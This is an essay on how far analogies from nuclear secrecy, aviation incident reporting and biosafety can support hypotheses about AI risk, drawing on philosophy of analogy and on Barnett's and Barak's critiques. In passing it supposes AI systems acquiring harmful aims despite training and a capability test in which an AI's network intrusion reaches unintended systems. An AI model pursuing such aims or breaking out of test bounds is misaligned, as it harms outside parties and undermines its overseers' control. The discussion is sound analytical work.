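# Historical technology analogies and AI risk: what they can suggest, what they can show, and which hypotheses to study

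## What an analogy claims, and three questions to ask of a hypothesis

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw analogies from the history of other dangerous technologies. They look at how governments guarded nuclear secrets, how airlines dealt with crashes, or how laboratories handled dangerous pathogens, and apply the lessons to AI. People disagree about what such an analogy contributes. It might supply only a question to study, or also a reason to study it, or even a little evidence about the answer. Three hypotheses about AI, one from each history, will serve as examples.

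An AI developer with a long lead over its rivals could build its most capable system first and then use the remaining time to make it safe. The secrecy hypothesis, which comes from nuclear history, is that hiding its methods will not keep a leading developer far enough ahead to do this.

The reporting hypothesis, which comes from aviation history, is that systematic reporting and independent investigation of incidents and near misses would make severe AI accidents rarer. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not. An investigation is independent if the investigators do not work for the company whose system failed.

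The containment hypothesis is that testing AI for dangerous abilities will itself sometimes cause harm outside the test. For instance, to find out whether a system can break into computer networks, testers may have to let it try, and the attempt could reach a network they never meant to include. The hypothesis comes from the history of biosafety, the practice of keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory.

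### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a form that fits arguments of this kind: one case resembles another in certain known respects, and the first has some further feature, so the second has that feature too, or one like it. The first case is the source (aviation, say), and the second is the target, which here is always AI. The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true, because it goes beyond what they contain.

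A case from pharmacology has all the parts of an analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in chemical structure to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. From these similarities alone, Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people later showed that it was an effective painkiller.

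Arguments of this form vary widely in strength. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable". Both arguments fit the template, so fitting it doesn't show how much an argument supports its conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy.

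### The reporting hypothesis in two columns

In a 1966 book on models and analogies in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Someone arguing from aviation to the reporting hypothesis might fill it in as follows.

| | Aviation (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Competing companies run complex systems on which many people depend | Competing companies run complex systems on which many people depend |
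| Known similarity | Some failures end without serious harm | Some failures end without serious harm |
| Known difference | An aircraft design can stay in service for decades | Developers often replace a model within a year or two |
| Not known to carry over | Investigators can often trace a failure to its cause | It is unclear how often investigators could do so |
| Inferred feature | Reporting and investigation made severe accidents rarer | Reporting and investigation would make severe accidents rarer |

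The bottom-left entry is a historical claim and a premise of the argument. If it is wrong about aviation, the argument fails regardless of what is true of AI.

Hesse called the relations between the columns horizontal. These are the similarities and differences a reader finds by going across a row. She called the relations within a column vertical. The important one here is the mechanism, the causal relation within the source that is supposed to hold in the target too. In aviation, the supposed mechanism is that a crew reports a near miss, an investigator finds its cause, and the manufacturer or airline changes a part or procedure wherever the same cause could operate. This prevents that cause from bringing down an aircraft later. The mechanism works only if near misses and severe accidents share causes. If they did not, an industry could report every near miss and fix its cause, and still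 have as many disasters as before.

A long list of similarities is worth little without such a connection. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately silly example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, follow the same logical rules. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

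Hesse therefore required that the vertical relations be causal, and that no one had shown that the target lacked the source's essential causal relations. According to the encyclopedia entry, the causal requirement is on the right track but too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He had listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its light, its crooked path and its power to melt metal, and he knew that points attracted the fluid. But he had no causal explanation linking those properties to the attraction. The reporting hypothesis, by contrast, is itself a causal claim about what a policy would do, so an argument for it can hardly avoid the question of mechanism.

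In the table, the known similarities are called the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the features that hold in the source but may or may not hold in the target are the neutral analogy. The inferred feature starts out as the neutral item that the argument singles out. Sources disagree about whom to credit for these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* credits Hesse, while its entry on analogy lists the terms after introducing the terminology of John Maynard Keynes, the economist, who published on the logic of probability in 1921. *Disanalogy as a failure of Deidealization* credits Keynes with introducing the distinction and Hesse with later developing it, which could reconcile the two accounts.

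Hesse's illustration compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move at random, which is a positive analogy. The balls are coloured and shiny and the molecules are not, but this negative analogy doesn't weaken the comparison, because colour doesn't affect how the balls collide. She was most interested in the neutral properties, those not yet known to be shared or not, because a physicist could use them to derive new predictions about gases and test them. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes considered a related kind of ignorance, in which someone does not know whether a feature is relevant to the conclusion. He held that an argument is weaker the more such features it leaves unresolved. Ignorance about the target can therefore be a good reason both to run a test and to trust the conclusion less.

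A disanalogy is a known difference between source and target. It is critical if it would stop the mechanism from working in the target. The table has one candidate, the short life of AI models. Suppose investigators trace a failure to a peculiarity of one model, and a few months later the developer replaces that model with one that doesn't share it. The repair then protects nobody, so the mechanism fails at its last step. If they instead trace the failure to the way companies supervise their models, or to a fault that successive models share, the lesson still applies after the model is replaced, and the disanalogy is not critical. Telling which case holds takes a detailed description of the mechanism and some knowledge of AI, not just a count of the differences.

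### Where a hypothesis came from, whether to study it, whether it is true

Once the table is full, we can ask three questions about the hypothesis in its last row: where it came from, whether it deserves study, and whether it is true.

Philosophers first separated the origin of an idea from its truth. Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938. As Aufrecht (2010) explains in *Values in Science*, Reichenbach used them to distinguish how scientific theories actually develop from their rational reconstruction. His own version was complicated, but in the usual reading, described in the encyclopedia's entry on discovery, discovery means conceiving a theory and justification means assessing its support. Karl Popper placed discovery firmly outside philosophy because how an idea occurs to someone may interest a psychologist but has no bearing on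 whether the idea survives testing. Analogies were treated as part of discovery. Rune Nyrup's preprint *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* recounts how Reichenbach and other critics grudgingly conceded that analogies sometimes guide scientists, but regarded this as a psychological curiosity.

Researchers have to choose what to work on before the results are in. In 1977, Larry Laudan distinguished this choice from the choice of which theory to accept. *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (Fischer 2026) summarises the contrast. In the context of acceptance, scientists choose a theory that they can treat as if it were true. In the context of pursuit, they choose one to work on, whether or not they find it acceptable. Laudan thought a theory could merit pursuit because of the rate at which it was solving problems, even if an older rival had solved more in total. To pursue a hypothesis,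 in this sense, is to spend time and money developing or testing it without accepting it as true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many writers treat pursuit as an early part of justification rather than a separate context, a weak appraisal that comes before the strong one. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, separates generating, pursuing and accepting a hypothesis, but argues that the first two should be judged by the same standard, whether the hypothesis is worth pursuing. The three also overlap in practice. For years some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks, and searched the lines in the light that atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating fork. The analogy gave them their idea, made it seem credible and guided where they looked next. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely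 different way.

Whether a hypothesis deserves study also depends on who would study it. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. The pursuer may be a single scientist or a whole community. The goals may concern only knowledge, or they may include practical ones such as preventing harm.

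The secrecy hypothesis shows how little the answer to one question can tell us about the others. Somebody came up with it by thinking about nuclear history, but the same facts would make it true or false if the idea had come from a spy novel. A developer that plans to rely on its lead may give the hypothesis only a one-in-five chance of being true and still have a strong reason to study it, because if it is true, the plan leaves no time for the safety work. A second developer, which is already doing its safety work as it goes along, may be nearly certain that secrecy fails and still see no point in paying for a study that would not change anything it does. Neither developer's decision about funding research affects whether secrecy will preserve a long enough lead.

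### Two senses of "plausible"

Arguments from analogy often conclude that a hypothesis is "plausible", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, probabilistic sense, a plausible hypothesis has some degree of support, and a reasonable person gives it more credence than before. John Stuart Mill had this sense in mind when he wrote that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion.

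The other meaning of "plausible" has no degrees. A hypothesis is plausible in this sense if there are enough initial grounds to take it seriously and investigate it, provided that a study is feasible and somebody cares about the answer. Joseph Priestley's argument of 1769 about electricity is an example. He knew that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, and no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so he reasoned that electrical force might too. Many other laws were compatible with what people knew at the time. If the argument worked, it singled out this one as worth investigating, without assigning a number to its plausibility.

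The two senses are easy to mix, and good scientists have used both at once. Darwin wrote in a letter of 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and asked in the same sentence why he might not test whether it explained the facts. Franklin asked whether it was not "probable" that lightning agreed with the electrical fluid in one more respect, and then called for the experiment.

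Much of the dispute over historical analogies comes from confusing the two senses of "plausible". Suppose an adviser tells a regulator that, given the experience of aviation, it is plausible that incident reporting would make severe AI accidents rarer. The adviser means that the idea deserves a trial. The regulator takes this to mean that reporting will probably work and makes it a rule, although nobody has offered any evidence about AI. A critic can make the reverse mistake by arguing that the resemblance to aviation leaves the probability unchanged and concluding that the reporting hypothesis is not worth studying. That conclusion assumes that only a gain in probability could make a hypothesis worth studying.

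Philosophers have argued over that premise for decades. N. R. Hanson held that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ in kind from reasons for accepting it, and that analogies can supply reasons for suggesting one. Wesley Salmon replied that the two kinds of reason are not fundamentally different, because to judge a hypothesis plausible is to estimate how probable it is before anyone tests it. Paul Bartha, who has drawn up criteria for when an analogy makes a hypothesis plausible, distinguishes in principle between a hypothesis that is worth investigating and one that is probable, but he expects a plausible hypothesis to have some support as well. Nyrup argues in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei* that an analogy can justify pursuing a hypothesis without making it any more probable.

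## The view that analogies supply questions and no evidence

On the strictest view, analogies are useful only for suggesting hypotheses, and only evidence about the target, in this case AI, can show whether a hypothesis is true. Someone who holds this view could read about the history of aviation and wonder whether incident reporting would make severe AI accidents rarer, but still deny that the history makes this hypothesis any more likely.

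### Duhem and Reichenbach

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem distrusted the models that British physicists used to picture electricity and magnetism. *Duhem on Maxwell*, which discusses his criticism of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, suggests he may have worried that physicists who identify a model with the theory can come to think that whatever the model represents is real. Duhem objected to some purely mathematical tools, such as vector algebra, for the same reason.

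Duhem accepted that analogies sometimes guide invention but gave them no part in justifying the result. Reichenbach held the same view, and *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* treats him as one of Duhem's intellectual heirs. Most philosophers then agreed, although the physicist Norman Campbell (1920) and Hesse (1966) argued against this view. Some critics went further than Duhem. Rothbart (2008), in *Scientific Prototypes as Analogies of Nature*, cites the philosopher Mario Bunge for the view that analogies are fictions for teaching students and don't even promote discovery.

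Reichenbach's reasoning, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), was that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, so a theory of knowledge can't simply describe it. The theory has to give a rational reconstruction instead, a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He compared this to a mathematician's published proof, which may look nothing like the way she found it. If she thought of her theorem while looking at soap bubbles, the proof is complete without mentioning them.

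But this distinction doesn't show that analogies belong only to discovery, so the strict view needs further arguments. Reichenbach also required the reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking. If a scientist offers a similarity as a reason for her conclusion, a faithful reconstruction has to include it, and we still have to ask whether it is a good reason.

### Barnett and Barak on AI

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people constantly mistake analogies about AI risk for arguments, and that speakers often intend them that way. In his view, such analogies leave listeners with what seems to be a specific and credible model of how future AI will behave, although nobody has such a model. His examples included comparing AI to a superior alien species invited to be our slaves, to the sorcerer's apprentice, and to an engineered virus.

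Barnett gave most attention to a remark by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. She had compared training an AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still attack you when grown, however well you raised it. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee conveys that an AI could end up with harmful aims despite its makers' efforts. But he saw no reason to think it shows that this is likely, any more than the retriever shows the opposite.

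Barnett had the same complaint about comparisons with human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Some writers infer that an AI could likewise acquire aims other than those its developers trained it for. Barnett asked why they don't compare training with what one person learns in a lifetime. He also cited an objection by Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, to a version of the argument that treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as the setting where the trained system is used. People alive today never lived in the ancestral environment, and they learn throughout their lives. They are more like a new copy of the system trained on different data than the old copy in new surroundings. If Pope is right, this difference critically weakens the analogy behind that version of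 the argument.

Barnett then sketched an opposite picture, in which AIs will come into being inside human society, learn from human writing, take on roles that people designed for them, and befriend hundreds of millions of us. He said he meant this to be evocative, not an argument. One reader objected that it made AIs sound like children, and that the same facts would sound alarming after an opening about inscrutable alien minds. Another was also irritated but then decided that this was more or less the point. If a reassuring picture is as easy to build as a frightening one, neither is much evidence.

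Countering an analogy with an opposite one works well when the original persuades by mood. An analogy with a stated mechanism is harder to reverse. To reverse the aviation argument, a critic would need to find an industry where the same kind of reporting and repair left severe accidents as common as before. Whether such an industry exists is a historical question that an invented comparison can't answer.

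A year before Barnett, the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023). He considers modern AI fundamentally new and thinks nobody understands it well enough to compare it confidently with anything else. He objects to the term "stochastic parrot", which portrays language models as stitching together words from their training text without reference to meaning. Barak grants that training rewards a sort of parroting, since it scores a model on how well it predicts the next piece of text. But he compares two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. By his rough calculation, the smaller one guessed the next piece of text with a probability of 14% and the larger one with 17.7%. On three-digit subtraction, the smaller one scored 9.2% and the larger one 94.2%. Thinking of the larger model as a slightly better parrot would miss this gap in ability, which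 is the most important difference between the two.

Barak also objects that calling AI a new species suggests intelligence is a single quantity, so that whatever has the larger brain wins at everything. Many human abilities improved together as we evolved, but AI need not develop the same way. He expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that we can think of as an individual creature, but doubts that the description will fit most AI systems.

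Barak uses analogies himself. He thinks human learning is a better comparison for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, than statistical learning is. Pupils do easy exercises before hard ones, so the comparison suggests that ordering an AI's training examples from easy to hard should help a great deal. In 2023 he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that it did. The analogy suggested an experiment, but researchers needed the results to learn whether the method worked.

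According to Barak, we can say at most that some aspect of AI is like something else, or that certain AI systems are like something else when people use them in a certain way. The three hypotheses can meet that standard. The reporting hypothesis, for example, depends on whether AI companies could learn from their failures as airlines did, so most differences between a language model and an aircraft don't affect it.

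### Counting similarities

Some defenders of analogy have tried to derive a probability from resemblance. Mill judged an argument from analogy by weighing the known points of agreement against the known differences. If two things agree in nine of ten known properties, he reasoned, the probability is 0.9 that they agree in any other. He added that we must know a good deal about both. He therefore accepted such inferences about newly discovered plants, because botanists know so much about plants in general, but dismissed Reid's argument for inhabited planets.

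The economist Roy Harrod gave this a mathematical form in 1956. We can represent the source as an urn with one ball for each of its properties, where a ball is white if the target shares that property. Suppose we have drawn ten balls at random and nine are white. If only half the balls were white, the chance of drawing at least nine white ones would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. So most of the balls are probably white, and the next property we ask about is probably shared.

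This requires a definite number of balls, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that properties have no such number, because the ratio of shared to known properties varies dramatically with how we count. In the comparison between aviation and AI, the score can change without our learning anything new about either industry. Suppose we start with two similarities, that competing companies run complex systems on which many people depend and that some failures end without serious harm. We add one difference, the shorter life of AI models. Two of the three known points are shared, so Mill's rule gives 67%. If we split the first similarity into three, since the companies compete, the systems are complex and many people depend on them, the score rises to four out of five, or 80%. If we keep the original similarities and instead split the difference into three, since investigators have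 less time to study a short-lived model, engineers have less time to repair it and the public has less time to benefit from it, the score falls to two out of five, or 40%.

I can't see a way to defend the sampling accounts against this objection, but it defeats only arguments that depend on the total amount of resemblance. An argument from mechanism depends on particular similarities. The reporting hypothesis requires near misses and severe AI accidents to share causes, and it doesn't matter whether we count that as one similarity or five. One of Barnett's readers made a related point about physics. A textbook may compare an electromagnetic field with a shaking string to explain something about fields, and the explanation doesn't depend on how alike fields and strings are overall.

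### Who chooses the similarities

Harrod's urn comparison also works only if the draw is random, and nobody chooses the similarities in an argument at random. Advocates look for features that the two cases share, while critics look for differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the presentation of an analogical argument is "always partisan". For example, a supporter of the reporting hypothesis will mention that both industries have competing companies. An opponent will reply that engineers design an aircraft part by part, whereas developers train a model and don't write out its behaviour, so the cause of a model's failure could be harder to find.

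This is a good reason to ignore how many similarities an advocate lists, but a weaker reason to ignore the similarities themselves. A similarity can be real and relevant even if an advocate chose to mention it, and readers can add what she left out. One reply to Barnett proposed that writers routinely present a rival analogy beside their own and explain where AI lies between the two.

Barnett suggested a stricter remedy, which is to look for every relevant past case instead of only those that evoke the favoured image. The result is a reference class, a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule, from which we can compute a frequency. To study the secrecy hypothesis, we might take every military technology that a government tried to keep secret and count how often a rival caught up within five years. Someone still has to choose the rule, and there may be so few precedents that this choice largely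 determines the result. But because the rule is stated, critics can see it and try another one. A reader of Barnett's post thought that analogies and reference classes differ only in degree, since two people who keep answering each other with rival reference classes are still arguing by analogy, and that less controversial classes are better.

The same reader proposed ranking analogies as low-grade evidence, below reference classes and explicit models of how something works. People could briefly answer one analogy with another, then turn to whether either holds. This is a sensible rule for debates, but anyone who accepts it has given up the strict view, because it counts analogies as evidence. Barnett is slightly less strict than Reichenbach. He called an analogy that serves as one example in a reference class a weak argument until someone makes it more rigorous, and he never claimed that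 analogies are useless in every case.

Another reader doubted that Barnett had anything better to offer. The AI systems in question don't exist yet, so nobody can observe them, and a "straightforward" extrapolation from current trends also assumes that the future will resemble something familiar. This reply is fair for the inner workings of an AI that nobody will build for years, but weaker for the three hypotheses, which concern companies, regulators and tests that we can already study.

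### Whether the source drops out

Suppose we ask the supporter of the reporting hypothesis why the experience of aviation should carry over to AI. She might set out her argument like this:

1. In any industry where near misses and severe accidents share causes, and where investigators can find those causes and companies can remove them, reporting and investigation make severe accidents rarer.
2. The AI industry meets these conditions.
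3. Therefore reporting and investigation would make severe AI accidents rarer.

The conclusion follows from the first two lines, and neither mentions aviation. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, uses "eliminativism" for the view that this is true of all appeals to analogy. On this view, the source only helps us find a general claim that covers both source and target. Once we have stated that claim, the source adds no further support for the conclusion. Aristotle's treatment of arguments from example follows the same pattern. To persuade the Athenians not to fight Thebes, a speaker reminds them that Thebes suffered from its war with neighbouring Phocis. If the Athenians already agree that wars against neighbours are bad, he can leave out the example.

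This is the best argument for the strict view because it applies even to an analogy with a clear mechanism. It also gives researchers good reason to study AI directly, since the second line is a claim about AI that aviation history cannot establish.

But the first line also needs support, and the source may provide it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that scientists can sometimes generalise from one careful experiment if they control the materials and know enough about the background. The history of aviation is not a controlled experiment, since airlines changed much else while improving their reporting. Still, if reporting did reduce accidents in aviation, the general claim held in one case. Dropping that case from the argument would hide part of the reason for believing the first line.

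A general rule doesn't always make the source redundant, either. In the 1980s T. R. Davies and Stuart Russell analysed arguments in which we know which factors determine an outcome but not what the outcome will be. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from them, a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If your car matches your neighbour's on all six, the two have the same value to that buyer. But the rule doesn't specify that value, so you still have to find out what your neighbour's car is worth.

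Often nobody can state a rule of either kind. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without knowing every factor that might affect the outcome, and one of the main reasons for the tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. If researchers could already state how a drug acts on every body with certain features, they would have much less need for animal tests. The researchers who tested meperidine on animals before giving it to people could learn from the results without first stating such a rule. Eliminativism is therefore false as a claim about all analogies.

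Animal tests show that a source can be informative without a known rule, but they don't establish that aviation is such a source for AI. Researchers can give a drug to some rats and not to others, repeat the trial in another species, and compare earlier animal results with what later happened in people. Nobody can rerun the history of aviation to see what would have happened without incident reporting, and there is no comparable record of earlier inferences from aviation to AI to check a new one against.

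Botting raises another difficulty for anyone who wants to drop the source. Arguments from analogy seem to get stronger as people add cases. If railways, hospitals and chemical plants had all had the same experience with reporting as aviation, most of us would take the reporting hypothesis more seriously than if aviation stood alone. That would be odd if the first case's only role were to suggest the general claim. A defender of the strict view can reply that the extra cases support the general claim, which then supports the conclusion about AI. But in that case the past cases are still evidence, although indirect.

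An argument can also use the source case without treating it as evidence. In a scheme by Bruce Waller, which Botting defends, the speaker starts from a case on which both sides agree, identifies the principle that best explains their agreement, and shows that the new case falls under it. Consistency then requires the listener to accept the new case too. Suppose a regulator makes airlines report near misses because these share causes with disasters. If she thinks the same is true of near misses in AI, she can't consistently exempt an AI company. But the argument shows only that her views would be inconsistent if she did. She could avoid the inconsistency by dropping the rule for airlines, and the argument gives her no evidence that reporting works in either industry.

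### Learning nothing new from a comparison

A Bayesian, who treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, has a further reason to doubt that analogies are evidence. In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, given background knowledge *K*, if and only if

Pr(*H* | *E* and *K*) > Pr(*H* | *K*).

In words, *H* must be more probable with the evidence than without it. Suppose someone points out the similarities between aviation and AI to an expert who already knows the history of aviation and the state of the AI industry. Everything in the comparison was already part of *K*, so adding it again doesn't change the probability of *H*, and the analogy doesn't confirm *H*.

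This argument is sound for an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of what she knows. Real experts haven't, and they may need the comparison to notice that something they know about aviation bears on AI. The argument also doesn't cover someone reading the accident history for the first time, because the facts are new to her. It shows that comparing adds no evidence to what an ideal reasoner already knows, but leaves open whether the historical facts were evidence when she first learned them.

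### What the view permits

Even on the strict view, an analogy can lead to important work. Barak recalls that Alan Turing designed his abstract computing machine in 1936 by modelling a human computer, a person who does sums on squared paper and whose next step depends on the symbols in front of him and his state of mind. Mathematicians have since proved many theorems about Turing machines. These theorems follow from the definition of the machine, so they would hold even if no person had ever worked that way.

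One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post suggested a small change of wording that would keep most analogies within these limits. We would say that two things alike in some respects may be alike in others, not that they must be. An interesting analogy would then start an investigation into whether the resemblance goes deeper.

A researcher could apply this rule to the containment hypothesis. After reading about a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory, she wonders whether a test of an AI system could similarly cause harm outside the test. She may say in her report that biosafety gave her the idea, but her evidence has to come from AI: how testers isolate their systems, what the systems did during the tests, and whether anything outside was affected. If she finds no usable records, then under the strict view her estimate must stay what it was before she read about laboratory accidents.

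## The view that analogies lend a hypothesis some support

Many people who reason from history think it can lend a hypothesis some support as well as suggest questions. On their view, someone who learns how pathogens escaped from laboratories can reasonably become a little more confident in the containment hypothesis, even before anyone has examined any AI tests. They disagree about where this support comes from and how strong it is.

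Mill was the most generous, since he counted every resemblance not known to be irrelevant. But we often can't tell whether a resemblance is irrelevant. For example, airlines and AI companies both employ a lot of lawyers. Someone who doesn't understand how reporting prevents accidents can't rule out this resemblance as irrelevant, so under Mill's rule it counts in favour of the reporting hypothesis.

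Textbooks on reasoning add that an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two cases, and more plausible the more modest its conclusion. These two criteria can conflict. Mill rejected Reid's argument for life on other planets because people knew too little about those planets, whereas the philosopher Susan Stebbing in 1933 found it "not unplausible" because its conclusion was modest.

### Bartha's criteria and the secrecy hypothesis

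Bartha starts from the mechanism rather than a list of resemblances. In a 2010 book, he set two conditions for a good analogy. There must be a clear connection, within the source, between the features the two cases share and the feature we want to infer. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so we must know of no critical disanalogy. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran states the resulting rule in his review of the book, also titled *By Parallel Reasoning*. An analogy makes its conclusion plausible if and only if we know that the two cases share at least one critical feature and know of no critical feature on which they differ. Minor similarities and differences then make the analogy stronger or weaker.

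What we count as critical can change as we learn more. Life on Earth needs an atmosphere and liquid water, so the comparison with Mars looked much worse once astronomers found that Mars had neither. It looked better again when they found that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold on Mars turned out to matter little, because some organisms live in Antarctic ice. Reid had counted moons among the similarities. But if life on Earth began in tide pools, as some scientists conjecture, the moons of Mars may be a critical disanalogy, because they are too small to raise tides.

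To apply Bartha's criteria to the secrecy hypothesis, we need a mechanism from nuclear history. Suppose that once a rival knows something can be done, it pays people to do it, and they get the methods by spying, hiring someone who knows them, or working them out themselves. Secrecy slows this down but doesn't stop it. The critical features are then rich, motivated rivals and methods that many people know or could rediscover. Both seem to be present among leading AI developers.

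We then look for a critical disanalogy. The blogger segyges points out in *Against doom and pause AI* that AI has nothing really equivalent to uranium, so physical controls are less effective, or at least very different. This difference doesn't stop the mechanism. A country that had stolen every drawing of the bomb still needed the material to build one. If an AI developer's rivals have no such obstacle, they should catch up sooner, which favours the secrecy hypothesis. Advanced computer chips might be AI's equivalent of uranium, and a leader might stay ahead by keeping them from its rivals. But then control of the chips would be preserving the lead, and the hypothesis is only about what secrecy can do.

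The harder problem is whether secrecy would last long enough. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a four-year lead would be ample for an AI developer that needed six months for its safety work. The secrecy hypothesis could therefore be false even if the mechanism carried over completely and every secret leaked as before. We can learn something from nuclear history about how long secrets last, but not about how long it takes to make an AI system safe. The analogy passes Bartha's test for the claim that secrecy eventually fails, but we need evidence from AI to support the claim that it fails too soon.

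Passing the test gives a hypothesis little support. According to Easwaran, Bartha himself thinks that an analogy can make a conclusion plausible but can never give it substantial support. One of his arguments concerns a used-car buyer who is still considering car A. She knows that car B shares some of the features she cares about, and she knows of no relevant difference between them. She should then still be considering car B too, since for all she knows it is just as good. In the same way, a pattern that is plausible in one field should be plausible in another that shares some relevant features and has no known relevant differences.

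That argument justifies keeping an option open, but the test is easier to pass when we know less. A difference blocks the analogy only if we know about it, so someone who knows only one relevant fact about AI will find fewer critical disanalogies than an expert will. This may be tolerable in a rule for deciding what to investigate, but a hypothesis shouldn't count as more probable because we know less about AI.

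### Norton's local facts

The philosopher John Norton thinks that no general criteria will separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, each analogy depends on what he calls a fact of analogy, a particular state of affairs that covers both source and target. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) explains the idea with Norton's example of Galileo, who in 1610 saw bright points on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks while the plains below are still dark. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, and he estimated their height reasonably well. According to Norton, his inference was justified because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way in both places. This assumption was risky, since something else might have caused the pattern on the moon. But if it was right, Galileo didn't need any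 further resemblance between the moon and the Earth.

For the secrecy hypothesis, the fact might be that methods known to a few hundred people reach a well-funded rival within a few years, whatever the technology. Norton would advise investigating that claim. The inference to AI is justified if the claim is true of both nuclear weapons and AI. Otherwise, no other similarity between a bomb programme and an AI company will justify it.

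Bartha agrees that this works for Galileo, and that nearly every successful analogy has some such fact behind it. He objects that we often don't know the fact when we need it. For example, the three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet at a single point, so it is reasonable to guess that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too. A general theorem covers both, but people can make the guess without knowing the theorem, and the guess may lead them to it. Likewise, the physicists who treated atoms as tuning forks had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate that way. Norton's account implies that they had no justification for the analogy, which seems too harsh.

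These examples are a better defence of investigating a guess than of believing it. The guess about the tetrahedron does seem fairly probable, but mathematicians have also seen many results extend from two dimensions to three, and that record supports it. The physicists had no such record, and they were wrong. When an analogy makes its conclusion more probable, something like Norton's fact usually supports the conclusion too, even if nobody has stated that fact precisely.

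### How an analogy could change a probability

A Bayesian who already knows the facts about both cases gains no new evidence when someone compares them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two difficulties. It may be impossible to put everything an analogy conveys into a single statement of evidence. People also often use analogies to introduce new hypotheses, which have no prior probability to raise.

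She might adopt a rule that lets a good analogy raise her probability without new evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows such a rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose that she gives the secrecy hypothesis a probability of 0.10 today, and knows that tomorrow she will hear an analogy containing nothing new and move to 0.20. Today she thinks 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the hypothesis is true, so she is willing to sell one. Tomorrow she will think 20 cents is fair and buy it back, losing 10 cents whether or not the hypothesis is true.

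Salmon's answer was to use the analogy earlier, in setting the hypothesis's prior, which is the probability we have to give it before evidence can count for or against it. Salmon thought that a serious hypothesis needs a prior high enough for observations to make it the preferred one, and that analogy is among the most important ways of showing that a hypothesis is serious. The prior can make a large difference. Suppose a later observation is a hundred times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 100). A hypothesis with a prior of 0.10 would rise to 0.92, but one with a prior of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 1 in 1,000, which most people would still ignore.

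The analogy helps to set the first probability, so there is no earlier probability to change and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. But we can use the history only once. A researcher who gives the reporting hypothesis a prior of 0.3 because of what happened in aviation can't then cite aviation as evidence to raise that probability further.

Some Bayesians also allow people to revise the prior of an old hypothesis when an analogy makes them think again. Archaeologists do something like this when they reinterpret old finds. Van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply because the revision follows no stated rule, but there is also no standard for judging whether the revision is correct. One person could hear Cotra's comparison with a baby chimpanzee and become more worried about AI, another could hear Barnett's comparison with a golden retriever and become less worried, and this kind of Bayesian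 would have no grounds for calling either mistaken.

### Black holes in the laboratory

The difficulty about old evidence disappears if somebody makes a new observation of the source. Physicists have done this for black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit a faint radiation, which astronomers have no practical way to detect. Where a fluid flows faster than sound, a sound wave can't travel back upstream, much as light can't get out of a black hole. William Unruh showed in 1981 that the mathematical models of the two systems have the same form, so the fluid should also produce a kind of Hawking radiation. Physicists have since built some of these fluid systems, which they call "dumb holes", in the laboratory.

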